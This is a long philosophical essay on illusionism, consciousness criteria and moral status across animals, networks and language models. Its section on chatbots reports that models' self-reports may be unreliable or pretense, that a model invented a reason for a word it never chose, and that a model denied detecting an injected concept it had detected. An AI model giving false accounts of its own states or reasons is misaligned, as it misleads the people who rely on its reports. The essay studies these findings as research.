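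An experimenter could separate fear from its symptoms by comparing a frightened pig with one that is excited about play. If both hearts are racing and only the frightened pig chooses the drug lever, the heartbeat isn't the cue. But this would show only that the pig recognizes the state, not that it represents the state as bad. Rats can learn to use aspirin as a cue, and nobody concludes that they represent aspirin as bad. To test whether an animal classes its own states as bad, an experimenter could reward it for pressing one lever during both anxiety and nausea and another during two pleasant states, then see which lever it presses when it is in pain. Choosing the first would suggest that it groups states by how unpleasant they are, since anxiety, nausea and pain have few symptoms in common.

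Under a wide criterion, the existing results are probably enough to show a self-model, because the pigs use a signal about their own condition and that signal can be wrong. The results don't yet show a valence illusion unless the criterion also counts ordinary avoidance, which pigs show without any levers. Even the improved test would fall far short of a narrow criterion, because an animal might sort its states perfectly by unpleasantness without representing any of them as private or ineffable.

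### What conscious perception makes easier

Another approach starts from people, who can say what they notice. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, argues that researchers can't simply apply a finished theory of human consciousness to bees. A theory with good human evidence describes an elaborate human mechanism, and doesn't specify how much of it an animal could lack and still be conscious. Researchers also can't do without theory and treat any behavior that has a conscious cause in people as evidence of consciousness in animals, because learned avoidance occurs even in rats' spinal cords after surgeons disconnect them from the brain.

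Birch proposes a compromise, the *facilitation hypothesis*, which holds that perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously makes it easier to apply a cluster of mental abilities to that stimulus. He suggests three abilities that may belong to this cluster.

The first is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap. In experiments by Clark and Squire, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air in the eye a second later. They learned to blink in time only if they were aware of how the two were related. When the tone and the puff overlapped, even distracted people learned the connection.

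The second is rapid reversal learning. Travers, Frith and Shea briefly showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear. The arrowheads influenced people's responses whether or not people consciously saw them. Only those who consciously saw the arrowheads learned the prediction and adjusted when it reversed, at least within blocks of 100 trials.

The third is learning across the senses, such as connecting a smell with a sound. The evidence for it is disputed. One team reported that people can link sounds and images without being conscious of either, but Birch suspects that some of those people heard the sound without recognizing it as a word.

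Bees seem to have all three abilities, according to Faunalytics' *How Should We Go About Looking For Invertebrate Consciousness?* Birch expects critics to say bees might do these things without consciousness, and agrees that finding the abilities isn't enough. The next step is masking, which keeps a stimulus from awareness, for instance by showing another image immediately after it. If a bee is like a person, masking should have the following effects.

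| Ability | Clear stimulus | Masked stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Learning across a gap in time | Present | Lost |
| Rapid reversal learning | Present | Lost |
| Learning across the senses | Present | Lost |
| Learning when the events overlap | Present | Kept |

Bees can't report whether masking has blocked their conscious perception of a stimulus. Birch argues that if one procedure removes all three demanding abilities but spares the simple one, this suggests both that the procedure blocks conscious perception and that the three abilities depend on it.

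A mask may simply weaken the signal, and a weak signal could be enough for easy learning but not for hard learning. Experimenters would first need to rule this out with a task that is as hard as the other three, doesn't depend on awareness in people, and can still be learned with the mask.

The list of abilities is also less certain than it was. Sleeping people can do some trace conditioning, and so can guinea pigs without a forebrain. Learning the exact length of the gap between the stimuli may still require awareness, and so may working memory. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. They can reach around an obstacle there, but not if they have to wait two seconds first.

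An illusionist can accept all of these experiments by reading Birch's "phenomenally conscious" as "of the kind that people report and describe as felt". If bees showed the whole pattern, their processing would have a division like the one between what people report and what they don't. That would be strong evidence under a criterion of medium breadth. But it would not show that bees misrepresent anything, because the abilities might come from broadcasting a signal widely through the brain, without any model of that broadcasting.

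### Seeing without minding

Most of this research uses neutral stimuli, such as arrowheads and tones. A fish could pass every test of conscious vision and still have no unpleasant feelings. The review *Animal sentience* (2022) lists finding better ways to separate conscious from unconscious affect as a key priority.

Many responses that look like suffering are poor evidence of it. Rats whose forebrains have been removed cry out when hurt, turn to the injury, lick it and attack, but they go back to grooming as soon as the harmful stimulus stops. Rats with severed spinal cords learn to hold a leg up to avoid shocks to the foot. Mimosa leaves close in response to a lit match, and close less if sprayed with a local anesthetic. Finding a response in a fish adds little evidence of suffering if the same response occurs in all of these subjects.

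Learning a completely new action for a reward is more promising, because there are few convincing cases of it in such subjects. For example, rats without a forebrain failed to learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water. Researchers could test directly whether this kind of learning requires a conscious reward by giving people a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One would show a pleasant image and another an unpleasant image, both too briefly to notice, and the third would do nothing. If people never came to prefer the one that shows the pleasant image, that would suggest they have to feel a reward to learn a new action from it.

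Existing studies come close to this but don't settle it. In one study, people gripped harder for a larger sum of money even when the picture of the money appeared too briefly for them to see, but the experimenters had already told them that gripping earned money. In another, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. They had a motive they couldn't detect, so we shouldn't treat effort as proof of a felt reward.

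The mirror test could also be adapted to study valence. Cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, can pass the test by noticing a mark on their own bodies, which suggests that they connect what they see with their own movements. In the adapted test, one kind of mark would come with a biting sensation and another wouldn't. If a wrasse later saw the first kind of mark in the mirror and reacted before feeling anything, it would have connected an image of itself with something bad happening to it. That connection would be much closer to a valence illusion than a flinch is, but it would still be about the body.

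### Processes that nobody reports

All of these comparisons assume that what people can't report is not conscious. The illusionist in the online discussion saw little reason to doubt this, and argued that producing illusions below awareness as well would take more resources than producing only the ones people are aware of. Most of the extra illusions would have little effect on behavior, so, on this argument, there should be evolutionary pressure against them.

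The inventor of the memory alert answered that if a hidden process were conscious, our high-level thoughts wouldn't detect it, so the fact that they detect nothing is no evidence either way. The inventor added that brains contain many simplified summaries that one part produces for others to use, and that these strongly affect behavior. For example, a burst of adrenaline is in effect a crude message to the whole body that there is danger.

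Both seem partly right. A second, hidden version of the full human illusion is unlikely, since nothing would use it, but this argument doesn't exclude simpler states that represent something as bad. Some visual illusions also seem to occur without awareness, so at least persistent error doesn't require awareness. Someone with a narrow criterion can therefore treat reportable processing as a reasonable guide, while someone with a wide criterion has to examine the hidden processes and may find that a spinal cord qualifies.

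### Networks with a model of their own attention

In machines, experimenters can build the self-model and then remove it. Andrew Wilterson and Michael Graziano did this in 2021 with a small neural network that learned by trial and error to catch a ball on a noisy screen. The network could move a "spotlight" that removed the noise from a small patch. In one condition, it also received a simple description of the spotlight's location, which served as its attention schema. The network learned to follow and catch the ball when it had this description but learned poorly without it, although it had enough information in principle. Disabling the description after training made its performance much worse.

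This shows that a model of attention can be useful for controlling attention, which the theory requires. But the experimenters supplied the model themselves, so the result doesn't show that one would arise naturally. Lotta Piefke and colleagues later gave a similar network spare capacity, and training determined how the network used it. The harder it was for the network to tell where its attention was, the more of this capacity it used to keep track. Graziano and other colleagues found that adding an attention schema to networks made them better at judging what other networks were attending to.

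These networks easily meet a wide criterion, since they have a useful self-model that can be wrong. They are also almost exactly like the first of Graziano's three imaginary machines, which could report only a list of locations. They would meet a narrow criterion only if training produced a model that depicts attention as something it isn't. Such a shortcut might be useful in a more complex network, but it would be of little use for tracking a spotlight on a small screen.

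### Chatbots and borrowed words

Language models pose the opposite problem, because they fluently describe ineffable inner qualities. They learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their experiences, and developers then train them to answer questions about themselves in particular ways. *Building Conscious* AI* discusses what Birch calls the *gaming problem*, which is that we can't trust what a model writes about its experience, since it would probably write much the same thing whether or not it had any.

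A model's denial that it has experiences is no more informative than a claim that it does. In 2025, Cameron Berg and colleagues suppressed patterns of activity in a language model that were associated with deception and role-play, and the model more often claimed to have experiences. When they amplified the patterns, it claimed this less often. One interpretation is that the denials were a pretense. Another is that suppressing the patterns weakened a trained habit of denial and exposed an older habit of writing like a person. The essay on building conscious AI also warns that developers who discourage such claims may teach a model to avoid reporting on its internal states at all.

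The essay's author thinks the problem is manageable if researchers test abilities and not just words, for instance by asking a model to predict its own performance. The author also rejects looking for consciousness in a network's wiring diagram. Birch pointed out that even a tiny network of one type technically contains a global workspace. The author replies that a network with random settings has the same wiring as a trained one, so researchers should look at what the trained network does.

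A more direct way to check a self-report is to change the internal state and see whether the report changes too. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed a particular concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on comparable material without the concept. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that stands for the concept. During an unrelated conversation, he added it to the model's activity *h* at one stage of processing:

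$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where *α* sets the strength. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

When the concept was injected at the best stage and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Human writing can explain why the model had words for noticing a thought, but it doesn't explain why the model used them only when a concept had been injected.

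Later experiments confirmed the effect but supported a narrower interpretation of it. Ely Hahami and colleagues got the same 20% from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but found that its success collapsed when they changed the task slightly. It was better at judging how strong the injection was, with up to 70% accuracy on a four-way choice where guessing would give 25%. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) found that the models they tested often detected something unusual but could not identify it, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model's answers usually denied any injection, although its intermediate activity showed that it had detected one. So a model's reports can understate what it detects as well as overstate it.

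On a wide criterion, detecting and reporting an unusual internal state is enough for a self-model, but then ordinary software that logs its own faults may also qualify. On a narrow criterion, success on Lindsey's test may count against a consciousness illusion, because the test rewards accurate self-reports and the illusion is a misrepresentation. A model with perfect introspection would describe lists of numbers and have no illusion.

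Another of Lindsey's experiments is therefore more relevant. He wrote part of the model's reply himself and included an out-of-place word, such as "bread". Asked about it afterwards, the model usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. This resembles the rubber-hand illusion, except that it concerns an intention rather than a hand. The model was wrong about itself because of an internal state, and not only because people write that way. Still, the mistake is about what caused a word, and it doesn't depict the model's processing as felt. An experimenter could at least explain the trick to the model and ask again, to check whether the mistake persists.

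Evidence of valence in language models is weaker. In 2024, Geoff Keeling and colleagues, including Birch, asked models to win as many points as possible in a simple game and told them that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was intense enough. But the pain was only described in the instructions, and the models could have been imitating the many examples in human writing of people making that trade. An experiment more like the one with the pigs would avoid words for feelings. Researchers would train a model to give one arbitrary answer while they held it in a certain internal state and a different answer otherwise, then see which new situations led it to give the first answer. This test would have the same limitation as the pig experiment, because a model could recognize the state every time without representing it as bad.

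## Choosing between narrow and wide criteria

Whether a pig at a lever or a chatbot with an injected concept has a consciousness or valence illusion depends partly on how demanding the criterion is, and we can't choose the criterion by experiment. Philosophers faced a similar choice decades ago when they tried to define mental states in general.

### Block's dilemma

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block argued that such definitions either attribute minds to things that lack them, which he called liberalism, or deny minds to things that have them, which he called chauvinism.

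One of his examples is a toy definition of pain, on which someone is in pain if skin damage puts them in a state that causes both a cry of "ouch" and a second state that wrinkles the brow. It would be easy to build a machine that meets this definition, with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two suitable internal states, but it would feel no pain.

A functionalist will say that the definition needs more detail, so Block imagined a system that would meet even a very detailed one. The government of China agrees to have its citizens imitate one person's mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens has a two-way radio and follows one rule, such as sending a certain signal if a certain letter appears on a satellite display and a certain input arrives. Together they control an artificial body and would make it respond to any input as the person would. Block doubted that this system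 would feel anything. He argued that our only reason to think it has a mind is that somebody designed it to act like us.

A condition added only to exclude an awkward case can exclude people too. Hilary Putnam stipulated that a creature in pain can't consist of parts that could feel pain themselves, because he didn't want a swarm of bees to count as a single sufferer. Block answered with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons and copy the behavior of those particles exactly. A person who eats food made of these ships gradually comes to consist of them. The person's neurons work just as before, so presumably the person can still feel pain, but Putnam's rule implies that they can't.

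A less arbitrary remedy is to require the same internal processing that psychologists find in humans, but this leads to chauvinism. Suppose we trade with Martians, watch their films and read their philosophy journals, and then psychologists from both planets discover that the two species think in very different ways. Perhaps one relies on a huge memory and the other works most things out afresh. If only human processing counts, we would have to deny that the Martians believe anything or enjoy their films. We could widen psychology to cover them, but then we would have to decide which other creatures it should cover. Block thought scientists might start with an intuitive list of creatures and look for laws that hold across it, though the result would depend partly on which creatures they met first.

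The same problem arises with inputs and outputs. A definition that mentions arms and legs excludes snakes, and one that mentions nerve impulses excludes machines. If a definition requires only inputs and outputs of some sort, a wealthy sheik could make Bolivia's economy meet it by rearranging the country's finances until they had the same structure as his own mind. Block was certain that Bolivia's economy has no mental states. He doubted that any description of inputs and outputs could include everything that has a mind and exclude everything that doesn't, but he presented this as a challenge to functionalists, not a proof.

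### How close the match has to be

*Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (Shevlin, 2021) raises a related difficulty for scientific theories of consciousness. Animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the mechanism that a theory identifies in people, so the theorist has to say how closely they must match it to count as conscious. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who defends global workspace theory, wrote in 2014 that consciousness is just the sharing of information across the brain, but also that the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state. A mouse might easily meet the first description but not the second. The volunteers in most experiments meet both, so the results support both descriptions about equally.

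Illusionist theories have the same problem. Suppose an octopus's model of its attention leaves out the physical parts, as Graziano's attention schema does in people, but depicts attention as spread across eight arms and the rocks they are touching. This model resembles the human one in some ways, but Graziano's theory has no criterion for how much resemblance is enough to count as a consciousness illusion.

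A realist about consciousness can treat this as a lack of evidence. So could Block, because he defines both failings as mistakes about which things have minds. Strong illusionists think there is no hidden fact about felt experience that could settle the matter.

Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, explains why complete knowledge of the brain wouldn't help. Suppose that whenever people introspect and report a feeling, their brains contain both a certain pattern of information-sharing and a certain kind of neural activity. A robot has the pattern without the neural activity. Neither fits the introspective description of feelings as simple, private and ineffable, because no physical process does. If the robot never introspects, it also makes no reports whose cause we could look for. We could know everything about the robot and still have to decide whether the pattern alone is enough. Kammerer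 first presents this as a problem for people who think consciousness is real and physical, then points out that it applies equally to the quasi-phenomenal states that illusionists put in its place.

Birch reaches a similar conclusion about one form of materialism. He argues that the concept of phenomenal consciousness could refer to any of several properties that always occur together in fully conscious humans but not in other animals. If so, many animals other than mammals have no determinate moral status.

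For an illusionist, a criterion can still be too wide or too narrow, but people with different values will disagree about which ones are.

### The case for wide criteria

*Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (Tomasik, 2014) starts from the premise that people are bad at judging whether a mechanism is conscious. If you described everything your brain does to a stranger, neuron by neuron and without words such as "vision" or "feeling", Tomasik expects that the stranger would take it for an automaton with no inner life. If we would intuitively deny that even a human brain described this way is conscious, we have little reason to trust the same intuition about an insect's brain.

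He also imagines robotic aliens visiting Earth. They find globs of carbon-based tissue that have changed the planet's surface, much as a colony of bacteria transforms a loaf of bread. The globs lack alien-consciousness, so the visitors regard Earth as a wasteland to fill with happy alien children. The aliens make no mistake about the physical facts. Their criterion excludes us because it is as narrow as ours would be if we required a human self-model.

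Tomasik thinks consciousness, like life, has no natural boundary. Viruses have genes and evolve, but they have no cells and can't reproduce without a host. Biologists have agreed on a definition of life, which he regards as one of many possible places to draw the line. The inventor of the memory alert had a similar continuum in mind when comparing simple nervous systems to an emoticon and brains to the Mona Lisa. Tomasik accepts that every physical process has at least a trace of consciousness, but his concern falls steeply as systems get simpler. He cares much more about insects than about plants or bacteria.

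Tomasik (2015), in *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, considers a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat. Signals of harm spread through its brain, its fear system releases stress hormones, it looks for a way out, and its synapses change to store a terrible memory. If the fish also judged itself to be conscious, that judgment would add only a little reflection to all this processing. Tomasik suggests that people used to think only "conscious" emotions mattered because they thought only those had real felt qualities. Someone who no longer believes in felt qualities needs another reason to think that only those emotions matter.

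The earlier comparison with a cuckoo clock and its diagram makes the same point less well, because the diagram doesn't affect how the clock runs, whereas a brain uses its self-model. A closer comparison would be a clock that contained its own diagram and used it for repairs. That clock would be more impressive than an ordinary one, but it still isn't obvious why it would matter morally.

Supporters of wide criteria also suspect that we are biased towards the processes our verbal thoughts can detect. Tomasik observes that the nerves in your hand do some of the same kinds of processing as your brain, but only the brain can describe what it is doing. This is a good reason to reconsider the processes we overlook, but it doesn't show that they matter, since we are probably right to overlook some of them, such as the chemistry of our livers.

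### Blackmore's watch

If there were a clear division between conscious and unconscious processes in people, a narrow criterion could at least start from it. The psychologist Susan Blackmore doubts that there is one. In *Delusions of consciousness* (2016), she argues that we are misled by asking ourselves whether we are conscious. Whenever we ask, the answer is yes, so we assume it would have been yes all along, just as someone who sees the light on whenever they open the fridge might assume it is always on.

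Her best example comes from climbing a steep hill with uneven steps. She had been noticing the rhythm of her climbing, and asked herself what else she had been conscious of a moment earlier. She remembered the crunch of her feet, her heavy breathing and the sun on her shoulders. Then she suddenly remembered that two steps before, she had lifted her arm, looked at her watch, seen that it was almost noon and decided she was on schedule. The memory was vivid, but she thinks she would have lost it completely if she hadn't asked.

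Measuring her attention wouldn't settle whether she was conscious of checking the time, since reading a watch takes a fair amount of attention. Asking whether her brain broadcast the information wouldn't settle it either. She would still have known roughly what time it was at the top of the hill, so the information must have had effects elsewhere in her brain. Blackmore concludes that the question has no answer. In Blackmore's view, people attribute consciousness to a process when they ask about it, and conscious and unconscious processes don't differ intrinsically.

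Checking a watch falls somewhere between the clear cases, which shows that the line is blurred. But the conclusion is too strong, because there are still real differences. People with blindsight can point to things that they say they can't see, and masking a picture reliably prevents people from reporting it.

Blackmore's view also favors wide criteria less than it first seems to. If consciousness is an attribution, one could conclude that creatures are conscious only while making the attribution. That would exclude nearly every animal, and people for most of the day. To get from Blackmore's view to a wide criterion, we have to add that a process can matter whether or not anyone attributes consciousness to it.

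### The case for narrow criteria

People learned to use words such as "pain" and "feeling" by talking about other people and a few familiar animals. A defender of narrow criteria can therefore say that the human case gives these words their meaning, and that we have less reason to apply them the further a system is from that case. Tomasik replies that consciousness is a cluster of similar things, and that nothing is infinitely far from the center of the cluster. But he accepts that by this reasoning almost everything resembles almost every concept a little. A slight resemblance to something valuable needn't have even slight value. For example, a stapler and a piano both have moving parts and make a noise when pressed, but nobody would pay anything to hear a stapler played.

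Augustine Lee, a critic of Tomasik, similarly argued that although a car can drive, its steering wheel doesn't have a small amount of "driveness". Tomasik grants the point, but answers that how much mind we see in simple physics is up to us, and that we should call a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. But then we can't use consciousness to find out what deserves moral concern, because our concern already determines what we call conscious.

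The disagreement over the continuum is about whether moral importance is present in small amounts even in simple systems, like detail in pictures, or appears only past some threshold, like a car's ability to drive. An emoticon has a little of the detail that the Mona Lisa has, but a pile of car parts can't drive at all until somebody has put enough of them together. Pictures and cars can both change in small steps. The inventor of the memory alert would shift towards the car comparison if neuroscientists discovered processing in complex brains that differed in kind from anything in a worm. Few of the differences researchers have found so far are clearly of that sort, but nobody has shown that importance has to increase as smoothly as complexity does.

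Very wide criteria also give little guidance. If everything counts, what we should do depends on how much weight each thing gets. A person has about 86 billion neurons, and a nematode has 302. If we weight them by number of neurons, one person counts as much as about 285 million nematodes. If we use the square of that number, one person counts as much as about 81 quadrillion. Including both doesn't settle which rule to use, or whether to weight by neurons at all. Tomasik himself remarks that someone who favors nothing over anything else has no preferences left, so being parochial is sometimes good. Narrow criteria need weights too, since a mouse and a person might both meet them, but they require fewer comparisons, and the creatures compared are more alike.

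The best argument for narrow criteria is that illusionism is supposed to explain why people believe in private, ineffable feelings. A specific kind of self-model might explain this, but a warning about computer memory can't. For that reason, the illusionist in the online discussion thought that only theories of this kind were on the right track. If our talk of consciousness has always come from such a self-model, it seems natural to look for the same kind in other creatures.

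But what explains why we talk about something needn't be what makes it important. A smoke detector explains why an alarm is ringing, but people leave the building because of the fire. The inventor of the memory alert asked whether the same might be true of suffering. Perhaps the animal does care about avoiding harm, and the illusion is only what we attach our concern to. The argument from explanation therefore supports a narrow definition of "consciousness illusion" much more than it supports a narrow definition of "moral patient".

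### Whether the illusion is what matters

Kammerer is an illusionist, but he thinks ethics should stop relying on consciousness altogether. He compares philosophers, who agree that sentience settles who matters but disagree about what it is and who has it, to believers who have agreed that God's will settles what to do but disagreed about what it is. One of his objections is that there is sometimes no definite answer to whether a creature is sentient, whereas moral status seems to need one. He admits that some people who don't believe in objective moral facts might accept indeterminate moral status.

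His other objection does not depend on indeterminacy. People are unusually confident that pain is bad because they seem to learn this just by attending to their own pain. But if introspection misrepresents pain, we should be much less confident in what we seem to learn from it about pain's value. Suppose scientists found a single brain process *F* that was present whenever people reported a feeling, and that every other creature clearly either had or lacked. We could then draw a sharp line, but we would still have to ask why *F* matters. We could no longer answer that its importance is obvious from introspection, because *F* is nothing like what we seemed to find when we introspected.

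Kammerer suggests desires as one possible replacement. When an animal is in pain, it usually wants the pain to stop, and this frustrated desire makes the pain bad. He thinks we can define desire by what it does, without relying on introspection. He also warns against looking for another all-or-nothing property. Desires range from a crude preference for some conditions over others, which even bacteria may have, to wanting something to flourish and wanting to go on wanting that. He thinks the more sophisticated desires matter more.

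But this brings back Block's dilemma. Block describes a Coke machine with two states. In the first, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel moves the machine into the second state, where another nickel buys the Coke. On a very simple functional theory, the first state is a desire for a dime and the second is a desire for a nickel. As Block says, nobody would claim that a Coke machine desires anything. To exclude it, we have to require more for something to count as a desire, and deciding how much more is another choice between narrow and wide criteria.

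Kammerer is right that once we choose a functional definition of desire, there is a fact about which creatures meet it. But the same is true of a functional definition of a consciousness illusion, and in both cases the hard part is choosing the definition. Desires do have an advantage when it comes to his other objection, because we have reasons to care about what creatures want that don't depend on how pain appears in introspection.

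In his 2024 paper on the ethics of illusionism, Frankish keeps consciousness as a source of value, but he uses the word to mean the reactions that introspection monitors. An animal can have these reactions without any illusion, so this position allows for wide moral concern. It also relies on his view that our judgments about the badness of pain are reliable.

Kammerer doubts that reliability. He considers the reply that introspection might be wrong about the nature of pain but right about its value, and thinks that anyone who says this now has to give a reason for it. One fairly good reason seems to be that we can check introspection against how people react to pain, such as how much they will give up to end it and how little else they can think about while it lasts. An introspective judgment that fits these reactions is probably not just a by-product of the illusion. But the check relies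 on the reactions, so it supports Frankish only because he had already located the value of pain in them rather than in the illusion.

Frankish and Kammerer therefore disagree more about the word "consciousness" than about practice. Both think pain is bad because of something functional, though neither thinks this is the illusion of phenomenal feeling. Both also expect differences of degree.

If our reactions to two earlier examples are sound, a consciousness illusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for things to go badly for a creature. It seemed horrifying to set a dog's leg after giving it only the drug that removes its belief that something is wrong, and it was hard to see how anyone could harm the machine with the inner glow of red.

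A valence illusion is harder to set aside. If an animal represents an injury as something that must stop, and this representation drives its efforts to escape, its state is very close to what Kammerer would call a desire. Someone who thinks valence illusions matter and someone who thinks desires matter may then be describing the same state in different words. They would disagree only if the first person also required the animal to believe that something matters, or to represent itself as feeling.

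### Seven systems and six criteria

The table below compares seven systems against six criteria, ordered roughly from wide to narrow. Adding the criteria one at a time excludes a system at the first "No" in its row. In disputed cells, "facts" means an experiment could settle the matter, and "meaning" means people disagree about what the criterion requires.

| System | Represents something | Represents itself | Has a lasting error about itself | Represents something as bad for itself | Depicts its processing as felt | Believes that something matters |
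|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty memory alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Disputed (meaning) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shlegeris's color agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed (meaning) | No |
| Nematode | Yes | Disputed (facts) | Disputed (facts) | Disputed (meaning) | No | Disputed (meaning) |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | Disputed (facts) | Disputed (both) | Disputed (both) | Disputed (meaning) |
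| Language model | Yes | Yes | Disputed (facts) | Disputed (both) | Disputed (both) | Disputed (both) |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of the plain answers are also open to challenge. On the widest readings, a thermostat represents cold as bad. Every "Yes" in the last row's fifth column assumes that illusionism is true. The human row unsurprisingly contains only "Yes", since people arrived at these criteria by thinking about themselves.

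The third criterion is a poor moral test. The memory alert meets it only while it has a bug, so a programmer could change its moral status by fixing one line of code. A mouse might stop meeting it by learning to see through the rubber-tail trick, but nobody would think the mouse mattered less as a result.

The fourth criterion excludes the alert, the thermostat and the color agent. It also passes the companion test, because a newborn with a burnt hand presumably represents the burn as bad. The sixth may not pass, since it is unclear whether a newborn believes anything. If only one of these criteria is to carry moral weight, the fourth is the best candidate, but it doesn't settle whether the nematode qualifies. Everyone in the dispute can agree that the worm recoils from harmful chemicals and learns from them, but they disagree about whether this amounts to representing the chemicals as bad.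 A better map of the worm's neurons may not change anyone's mind about that.

The table also shows that "narrow" and "wide" don't form a single scale. A short Python program has a better claim than a nematode on the fifth criterion, but a worse one on the fourth. A nematode and a language model are both hard to classify, but for opposite reasons. The nematode behaves as if some things are bad for it but can't describe itself, while the model describes itself fluently but it is unclear whether anything is bad for it. Making a criterion stricter by requiring more self-description will move it towards including the model and excluding the nematode, while requiring more of an animal's reactions to harm may do the reverse.

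## Acting when no sharp line can be drawn

A charity has to decide how much to spend on nematodes, if anything, even if nobody can say whether a worm that recoils from a chemical represents the chemical as bad. The right decision depends partly on why nobody can say. There may be a sharp line that we haven't found, or words such as "conscious" and "believes" may be vague, like "tall", and have no sharp line.

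### Why the boundary may be vague

Muehlhauser expects "conscious" to turn out to be a fuzzy term like "alive" rather than a precise one like "water". Chemists can identify water by its formula, H₂O, but there is no such test for life, as borderline cases such as viruses show. He thinks consciousness will turn out to be many capacities that vary separately from one animal to another, and that once scientists can describe these, there will be little point in arguing about where to draw the line. He expects the line between conscious and unconscious processes within a single brain to be fuzzy too.

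Carruthers draws the more radical conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious. He identifies consciousness with the broadcasting of certain information across the brain. In people, broadcasting is all-or-nothing, because a signal either crosses a threshold and spreads widely or doesn't. But the systems that receive the broadcast differ between species. Some animals have rudimentary versions of the human systems for reporting and reflecting, others have none, and two species may resemble us in different ways. In *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers holds that a state can't be partly phenomenally conscious, and that nothing in the way people apply the concept to themselves determines how closely an animal must resemble us to be conscious.

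We could look for a fact of the matter by asking whether a monkey would judge its own state to be like a person's pain. Carruthers replies in *5. The Positive Semantic Argument* that a monkey could make this judgment only if it could reflect on its own states, and such a monkey would have a different mind from the one we were asking about. Criteria that connect an added module to a system have a similar problem. Carruthers accepts that his conclusion also applies to human infants.

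In *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2018) says that none of this should worry us. He argues that someone who knew exactly how a salmon's brain worked would learn nothing more from being told that the salmon was conscious. He recommends asking how different minds work and how much minds of each kind matter.

Critics have made two objections to the argument. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* accuses Carruthers of a double standard, because he treats the intuition that consciousness has no degrees as beyond challenge but gives up the equally strong intuition that there is always a fact about who has it. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, argues that the reasoning would also imply that there are no facts about consciousness in humans. An illusionist can avoid the first objection by giving up both intuitions.

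### Whether anything can be half conscious

Michael Tye and Jonathan Simon think that borderline consciousness is impossible. Simon compares consciousness to a lamp, which is on if it gives off any light at all, however dim. Similarly, someone who is nearly asleep may have only faint, confused experiences, but those are still experiences.

An argument in Simon's *Vagueness and Zombies* (2016) supports this comparison. He claims that every borderline case has some description that shows competent speakers why it is borderline. For example, a height of five foot ten shows why a man is borderline tall among ordinary European men. A creature might be borderline conscious if, say, a signal reaches almost enough of its brain to count as broadcast. But if zombies are conceivable, we can conceive of a creature that fits this physical description and definitely isn't conscious. The description therefore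 doesn't show that a creature is borderline conscious, and Simon argues that no other physical description would do better.

Descriptions of experience don't seem to help either. Suppose someone listens to quieter and quieter sounds until they can't tell whether they heard the last one. They may still have stopped hearing the sounds at an exact point without knowing where it was.

Tye accepts that consciousness is sharp, but notes that every physical process that might explain it comes in degrees, so a cutoff anywhere along such a scale would be arbitrary. He proposes that there is no cutoff, because even the most basic particles have a simple kind of consciousness. This consciousness passes to a whole creature only if the creature has representations "poised" to guide what it does. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of Tye's book, objects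 that being poised is also a matter of degree, so any line would again be arbitrary.

These arguments are very weak if illusionism is true. The review suggests that belief in a sharp boundary may rest on a mistaken dualist picture, much as people once thought nothing could be half alive because they believed in a vital force. Illusionists can also explain the apparent sharpness as part of the illusion. If introspection depicts experience as simple and without parts, it will seem that experience can't be partly present.

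An illusionist can even accept Simon's conclusion that phenomenal consciousness has no borderline cases. If it doesn't exist, nothing is a borderline case of it, just as nobody is a borderline case of a witch. But illusionists need to apply a different sort of description, such as "represents an injury as something that must stop". A zombie would fit that description as well as its conscious twin, so Simon's argument doesn't apply to it. A worm whose alarm signal outlasts the harm by half a second and can trigger only two movements would be a borderline case.

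### Degrees of weight and sharp cutoffs

The illusionist in the online discussion supposed, as an example, that nematodes believe to degree 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, that things matter. This figure measures how close the worm's state comes to being a belief, not how confident the worm is or how bad things are for it.

We could act on this figure by converting it into a moral weight. On the simplest rule, a nematode's interests count a tenth as much as they would if it fully had the belief. But we could just as well square the figure, which would reduce the weight to a hundredth. The size of the interests is a separate question. Muehlhauser suspects that crabs and insects, if they are conscious, might matter several orders of magnitude less than most mammals, though he calls this a hunch.

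Another way is to treat vagueness as uncertainty about where to put a sharp cutoff. Each precise version of the criterion says that a state counts as a belief if its degree is at least *c*. If *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then

$$P(\text{nematodes count}) = P(c \le 0.1) = 0.1.$$

Someone who finds high cutoffs more plausible will get a lower probability. If their probability density for the cutoff *c* is 2*c*, for instance, the probability is $0.1^2$, or 1%.

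On the simplest rules, the two methods give the same expected value, since a guaranteed tenth of something is worth as much on average as a 10% chance of all of it. But with degrees of weight, every nematode definitely matters a little, whereas with a cutoff, the same *c* applies to every nematode. There is then a 10% chance that all of them count and a 90% chance that none do, no matter how many there are.

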